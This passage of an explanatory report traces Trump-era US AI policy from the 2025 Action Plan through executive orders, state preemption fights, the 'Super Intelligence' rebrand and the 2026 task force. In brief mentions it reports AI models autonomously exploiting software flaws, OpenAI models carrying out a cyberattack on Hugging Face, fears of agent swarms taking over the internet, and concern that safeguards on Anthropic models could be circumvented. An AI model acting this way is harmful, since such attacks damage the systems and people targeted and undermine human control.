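The next day the White House collected dozens of statements praising the plan in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House chose the entries, so the collection is worthless as a survey of opinion, but it gives a fair idea of who expected to gain. Joel Kaplan of Meta said the plan would create "the right regulatory environment" for companies like his to invest in America. Arvind Krishna of IBM praised its support for open innovation. NetChoice, the trade group that had attacked Biden's order, was glad that the government would help the private sector where it could and "otherwise, get out of the way". The National Mining Association saw a future for coal plants, and an association of oil and gas workers said more data centres would mean more drilling.

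Critics objected to the same list of beneficiaries. Edwards (2025) reported in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation* that they called the plan a big favour to Big Tech. Labour, consumer and environmental groups backed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", arguing that technology and oil lobbyists should not write the country's AI policy. Vance's question from Paris supports their case, because some of the largest companies had welcomed the plan. But parts of the plan would help smaller firms. The White House encouraged developers to release models that anyone can download and modify, and proposed a market in which startups and universities could buy computing power without long contracts.

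People who worried about catastrophic risks responded to the plan more favorably than the administration's language might suggest. Anthropic, an AI company that emphasizes such risks more than most of its rivals, welcomed the proposals on safety testing but also asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls. Mowshowitz, the newsletter writer who had liked Trump's tone on the podcast, thought most of the concrete proposals were good but disliked the rhetoric about racing for dominance.

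The rhetoric could affect which of the 90 recommendations agencies act on. An agency without the money or staff for all of them has to choose, and officials who have heard that the greatest threat is losing the race will probably not start with interpretability.

### The ten-year moratorium

While the White House was writing the plan, Republicans in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI. With no federal AI law in place, several states had passed their own. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by automated systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives passed Trump's large tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. When federal law overrides state law on the same subject, it is called preemption.

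Some Republicans objected to the clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, usually a close ally of Trump, said she had voted for the bill without knowing the clause was in it. She argued that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, and that it was dangerous to stop states from regulating it. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the clause.

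In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium on state AI laws as a condition on federal money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to strike the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the count suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the vote showed that the moratorium could not pass in that form.

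Three weeks later the White House was more cautious in the action plan. Agencies that fund AI would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective. The plan also said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

Trump went well beyond this in his speech the same day. He wanted "one common sense federal standard that supersedes all states", although someone had warned him that the idea was unpopular. He argued that with 50 sets of laws, the most restrictive state would rule, and that one hostile governor could put a company out of business.

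The argument has some force for rules about how to build a model, since a developer usually sells the same model everywhere and would find it hard to follow such rules in one state only. It is weaker for rules on how a local employer or hospital uses AI, which need not affect anyone elsewhere. The larger difficulty was that no federal standard existed. Trump had asked for one, but neither he nor his advisers had yet said what it should contain, so overriding the states at that point would have left many of the matters they regulated without any AI law.

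### Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In the order, he complained of a patchwork of 50 state regimes that was especially hard on startups. He also claimed that Colorado's law might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently.

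Order 14365 works indirectly because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Congress can override a state law by statute, an agency can sometimes do so with a rule that Congress has authorised, and a court can strike one down. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, for instance on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce in other states. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the most burdensome state laws.

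States on that list could lose some of their funding from a $42 billion federal broadband programme, though not the money for building networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could give grants only to states that agreed not to pass conflicting AI laws, or not to enforce existing ones. The threat of losing money may work even if the lawsuits fail, since a state that needs the money might comply before a judge rules. But Congress controls federal spending, and a state can argue in court that the president has no right to add conditions Congress did not approve.

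Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said a few days before the signing that an executive order could not preempt state legislation and that only Congress could. He was planning AI rules for Florida at the time, including protections for children.

Trump told his advisers to draft a law for Congress, which became the legislative framework of 2026. He said the law should not override state laws on child safety, on most questions about data-centre construction, or on a state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposed law. The order does not prevent the task force from suing a state over a child-safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

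## Trump's statements and actions on AI in 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the proposal that Trump had requested in Order 14365. Its four pages of recommendations to Congress described the federal standard that his advisers wanted in place of state laws. Much of the document concerned what governments should not do.

States would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, and they could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. They would keep their general laws against fraud and the powers that Trump had exempted in Order 14365. Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards.

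Under these recommendations, states could not write safety rules for building frontier models, and no new federal office would do so instead. The closest thing to a safeguard was a request that national security agencies have enough technical skill to understand such models and that they plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers.

The White House was firmer about harms with identifiable victims. It proposed requiring AI services likely to attract minors to have some form of age check and features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also said Congress should consider protecting people from unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and news. Such a law could cover the fake endorsement Trump complained about in 2024.

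The White House wanted Congress to stop the government from pressing AI companies to change content for partisan or ideological reasons. It is debatable whether this would restrain Trump's own order against "woke" AI, because he had used the government's buying power rather than a direct command.

The administration wanted its recommendations to become law by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) noted that they were not tied to any bill and would be "incredibly hard" to pass even with Republicans in control. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped sink the 2025 moratorium, released her own 291-page draft. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption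 of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By mid-September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to do it, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*.

### The June order on testing

Trump acted on frontier models before Congress did. The legal news service Mondaq attributes his order to the arrival of models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own and at scale.

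Trump was due to sign the order on May 21 but postponed it. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), he said he did not like "certain aspects" of it, and he reportedly changed his mind after calls from technology leaders and from David Sacks, who had by then left his post as AI adviser. Trump said he worried that the draft would "get in the way of" American competitiveness. Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the signed order, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) stresses how much of the draft survived.

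Trump signed the final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the developer would help choose. The aim was to let critical infrastructure operators look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had the same tool. A clearinghouse under the Treasury would check any flaws found and help distribute the fixes.

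The scheme was voluntary for developers. Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, it cannot be read to authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still called the order a "marked change" from his largely hands-off approach.

The June scheme is weaker than Biden's reporting duty because it is voluntary and its test covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons or a model's ability to escape control. But it goes deeper in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself, whereas Biden had asked only for the results of the company's own tests. According to sources in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the Commerce Department had handled reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October.

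In June the government also banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Biden's section 4.2 had provided no power to do this. Garekar (2026) explained in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that officials had to use export control law because the country had no safety law specific to AI. The ban was the most forceful federal action against an AI model in the whole period, taken under a president who had promised to remove barriers. It may also have made developers feel less free to refuse the voluntary reviews. But a ban under export law gives other developers little idea of how safe a model has to be. Anthropic was also on bad terms with the administration, so an outsider could not easily separate the security concern from the quarrel.

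### September 14: "hoax" and "conspiracy"

In July 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack in an essay calling for slower development. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". He asked for outside scrutiny, safety standards shared among democracies, and negotiations with China, arguing that one company slowing down would not be enough.

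Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support. They were among the people whose lead Trump had said he was protecting.

Trump responded in a post on Monday, September 14: "There is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers". He wrote that only China was happy about it, that the one guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. The Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also quotes a second post, in which he attributed the worries to America's lead and warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

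Garekar reported that Trump used the word "hoax" that day in a five-minute phone call with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who was on stage at an event in Los Angeles. Trump dismissed the idea that robots would take over the world, saying "That's not going to happen." Huang, whose company would lose chip sales in a slowdown, also thought the risks were overblown.

This was a change from 2024, when Trump mentioned on Logan Paul's podcast that some people feared an AI takeover but did not say whether they were right. Now he said they were wrong, but gave no technical reason. Neither of his answers addressed Amodei's actual example, which was about a swarm of agents breaking into computers and did not involve robots.

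Trump questioned the executives' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks argued almost the opposite, that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in front. Both men distrusted the executives, but the same rules can hardly both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. Sacks made a better point when he wrote that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. Amodei answered that the company's rivals would carry on.

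Trump's own posts were also hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". He wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which implied that there had been something to stop. He offered this as proof that he was a sufficient guardrail. He rejected legal control of AI companies while claiming that he could control them himself. No new restriction followed the posts.

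### The "Super Intelligence" order

On September 29, Trump met technology executives at the White House, where the executives signed an accord. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump then signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI. He had been complaining about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change with the words "Ushering in Super Intelligence".

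The order has little practical effect beyond requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It does not alter existing laws, as Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes, and it puts no duty on companies. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

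For the time being, Trump defined "superintelligence" using an existing statute's definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. An email spam filter probably qualifies. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The new usage makes the debate harder to follow. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to ban superintelligence, and an official using Trump's definition could read that as a proposal to ban all AI.

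Compliance has been uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a State Department page describes a project as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep the old term. Trump called people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

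### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The task force had 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, listed preventing overregulation among the task force's aims.

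Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's AI task force. Accounts differ about who shares the job. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, while Curi calls Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, a co-chair. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

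The members have to settle a dispute inside the administration. Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including the voluntary reviews. Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, were wary of anything that might slow development or shield the leading companies from competition. Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, because "we need to win", but the factions disagree about how to do that.

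Kupor argued against legislation because AI changes so quickly that fixed rules would soon be based on outdated knowledge and have unintended effects. This is a fair objection to writing technical thresholds into a statute, but a weaker one to letting an agency set and revise them. Kupor also thought the force might divide AI regulation among several agencies.

In the meantime, officials were relying on companies to police themselves. Kupor and others believed that outside audits reported directly to company boards would have consequences under securities law as serious as those of government oversight. But securities law protects investors, and some dangers to the public don't affect a company's share price.

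The force had held its first meeting by October 16. Christoph (2026) described its task as reining in AI without giving up America's advantage in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, an article for the conservative site RedState. In December, Giella credited the force with guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI, but the Justice Department issued that guidance and may have been referring to its own task force.

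### November and December

In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Seven weeks earlier he had presented himself as the only guardrail needed. The condition about China was not new, and it is hard to meet because almost any binding rule on American companies could give China some advantage.

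In September, Washington announced an AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Trump discussed AI with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards he said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

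Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Nothing else Trump had done came as close to addressing his 2024 fear of a nuclear war started by mistake. But according to Voice of America, a federal broadcaster, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. An unwritten promise can still influence two leaders who want it to hold, though neither side can cite a text if they disagree about what it covers.

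On November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Neither this statement nor the earlier one about guardrails appears to have led to a binding rule by early December.

Trump made his latest remark on December 4, while explaining why he preferred the new name. He said AI was not artificial but super, then added that "Sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". He had called for the same care in much the same tone on the podcast in June 2024, and he proposed no measures on either occasion.

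### A softening, or a change of tone?

Trump moved far enough in three months to suggest a real softening. In September he called the fears about AI a hoax, in October he asked a task force to report on the risks, and in November he raised the subject of guardrails with the leader of the country he most wanted to beat. Officials who favoured oversight had seats on the task force. He may also have learned something from the warnings, which now came from the heads of the leading AI companies and followed a real attack.

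However, Trump never withdrew the word "hoax", and in November he acknowledged dangers and ruled out robust regulation at almost the same time. He also had an electoral reason to sound more careful. AI had become a liability for his party before the November midterms, with many voters opposed to new data centres and worried about jobs and schools. Changing his tone did not hurt his standing with the companies, whose obligations stayed the same.

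The second reading fits the events of the autumn better, at least until the Super Intelligence Force issues its report. Policy had still changed since 2025, and the larger change came in June, when the government began asking for early access to frontier models and briefly banned two of them. Trump was already acting on one of the dangers when he called the fears a hoax in September.
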